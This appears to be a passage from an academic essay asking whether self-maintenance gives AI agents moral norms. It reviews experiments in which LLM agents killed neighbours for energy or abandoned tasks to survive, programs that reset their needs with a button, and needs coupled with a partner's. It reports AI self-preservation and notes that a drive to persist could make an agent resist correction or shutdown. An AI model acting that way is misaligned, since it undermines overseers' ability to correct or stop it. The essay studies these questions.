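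The results support that explanation better than the idea that the models have a survival norm of their own. All the agents in the first experiment had the same need for energy, yet GPT-4o usually killed its neighbor while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. The models also behaved inconsistently across the two experiments, in ways that a general drive to survive would not produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but always headed into the poison, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away but usually avoided the poison.

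The sentence about a game changed GPT-4o's behavior without changing its need for energy, which suggests that the model was responding to a description. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people also behave differently in a game, where they believe that nobody will really die. GPT-4o may have changed its behavior because of the same belief, which would have been correct in this case.

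A pattern learned from human text could still be the model's own norm, just as honesty is the sister's own norm. But the norm would come from self-maintenance only if the behavior depended on what the system needs to keep running, and not just on how someone describes its situation.

### When survival displaces a task

Seven of the eight models always complied when the path to the treasure was safe (GPT-4o-mini complied 50 percent of the time), so the danger clearly affected some of them. But the models that turned back may not have been putting survival before the task. The models that always complied despite the poison advanced only about 6.7 steps through it, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, so they may have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that expected this could have turned back because the task was hopeless.

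Even if self-preservation did displace the task of collecting treasure, survival norms could still have moral content. The task is not a moral duty, and hardly anyone would blame a person for refusing to die for it. Moral norms can also displace one another, as when someone breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help at an accident.

A better reason to think survival norms lack moral content is that they don't depend on what the task is worth. Under a norm of self-preservation, a model should avoid the poison whether the treasure is medicine for a dying child or stolen money, and it may take the stolen money if the path is safe. Masumori and Ikegami did not vary the task's purpose in this way, but doing so would show whether a model's caution was sensitive to anything besides danger.

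### Needs that a button can satisfy

Some researchers build needs into a program instead of leaving it to learn to talk about survival from text. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained a program to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The program had three "needs" that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Metoyer defined the program's drive as the sum of the squares of these needs, and rewarded the program whenever the drive fell and when it reached the goal.

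The program learned the task in 71 of 80 runs. Metoyer then added a button that reset all three needs to zero, and the program learned the task in only 2 of 80. The needs stayed low, but the door usually stayed shut. Relieving needs alone earned less reward than also reaching the goal. The drive started at 0.75, so relieving needs could earn at most that much, whereas pressing the button once or twice and then reaching the goal would have earned at least 1.46. The program's actions remained close to random, so it is more accurate to say that it failed to learn the task than that it preferred satisfaction. In one version, a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for all 20 runs to succeed.

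If a drug switched off a starving animal's hunger, the animal would still starve, but Metoyer's program lacks nothing once it resets its needs. This supports Froese and Ziemke's (2009) argument in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that a robot with inputs labeled "hunger" and "thirst" wants a drink only in a metaphorical sense, even though the inputs affect what it does.

### From one's own needs to another's

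Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used built-in needs to study helping. One program could reach food and carry it to a partner that could not. Its reward came from keeping its own energy near a set level. It did not learn to feed the partner, even when it could observe the partner's need. It did learn when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own:

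D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

In one test, the program had to work out its partner's state from outward signs. The pair survived together for about 356 steps when the program could only observe the partner's need, about 2,147 when that need counted as part of its own, and about 2,625 when it could also observe the signs directly.

The run ended for both programs if either one's energy went too far out of range, so the first program already depended on its partner to keep running. It still did not help its partner, probably because of how Yoshida and Man calculated the reward. Reward was the program's only standard, and over a whole run the rewards add up to roughly the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A well-fed program therefore lost almost nothing when its partner's death ended the run for both.

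*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) reports the same result with a hand-built program that plans only for its own predicted state. Turning off the link to the partner's need, or feeding it the wrong partner's energy level, stopped all helping. When staying alive took more energy, even linked programs failed to help in time. Because the program is deterministic, its repeated runs are not independent evidence, but the comparison does isolate the link as the cause.

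Giving these systems needs of their own was not enough to make them help. The designers also had to add a link to the other's need, much as the accounts of moral obligation had to add a premise about why other people matter. The link works like sympathy, a familiar reason to help. But if the linked program had a button like Metoyer's, it could relieve its distress without feeding anyone. Likewise, the starving man could feel better by looking away from the child, but that would not make it right to take the loaf.

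Christov-Moore and colleagues are more hopeful about what vulnerability could do. They argue that an agent that can really die has to keep its future options open, and that other agents can widen or narrow those options. Over a long enough period, it would benefit from keeping others in good condition, and it might come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. This could well produce cooperation, but it gives the agent no reason to care about someone who will never be useful. A widow who has lost her savings to a swindler, for example, is no longer useful to him. Christov-Moore and colleagues also concede that an agent with a drive to persist might resist attempts to correct it or shut it down.

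### Who does the upkeep

None of these experiments separates the effect of self-maintenance from the effects of wording, training and human help. A controlled comparison could do so with two groups of agents built on the same model. The agents would need to learn from experience and have memory and tools that wear out. Agents in the first group would earn the money for their repairs and carry them out themselves. Engineers would repair the agents in the second group, keeping each in the same condition as a counterpart in the first.

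Half of each group would read a description of their situation in terms of life and death, and the other half would read one in terms of parts and accounts. Every agent would then get the same requests, including well-paid offers to help with a fraud and appeals from people who could never repay a favor. The model would have to accept these requests sometimes and refuse them at other times, because otherwise the experiment could not detect a difference. Nobody could reward the agents for behaving well or build other people's needs into theirs, and the researchers could not change the design until the experiment ended.

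If only the wording affected how the agents behaved, patterns learned from human text would be the best explanation. If the agents that did their own upkeep took more of the fraudulent work, their stake would have made them less likely to follow the moral norm. If they refused more of it, and helped strangers even when this left them short of money for repairs, that would be good evidence that self-maintenance can give rise to moral behavior, though it would not show that self-maintenance justifies that behavior.
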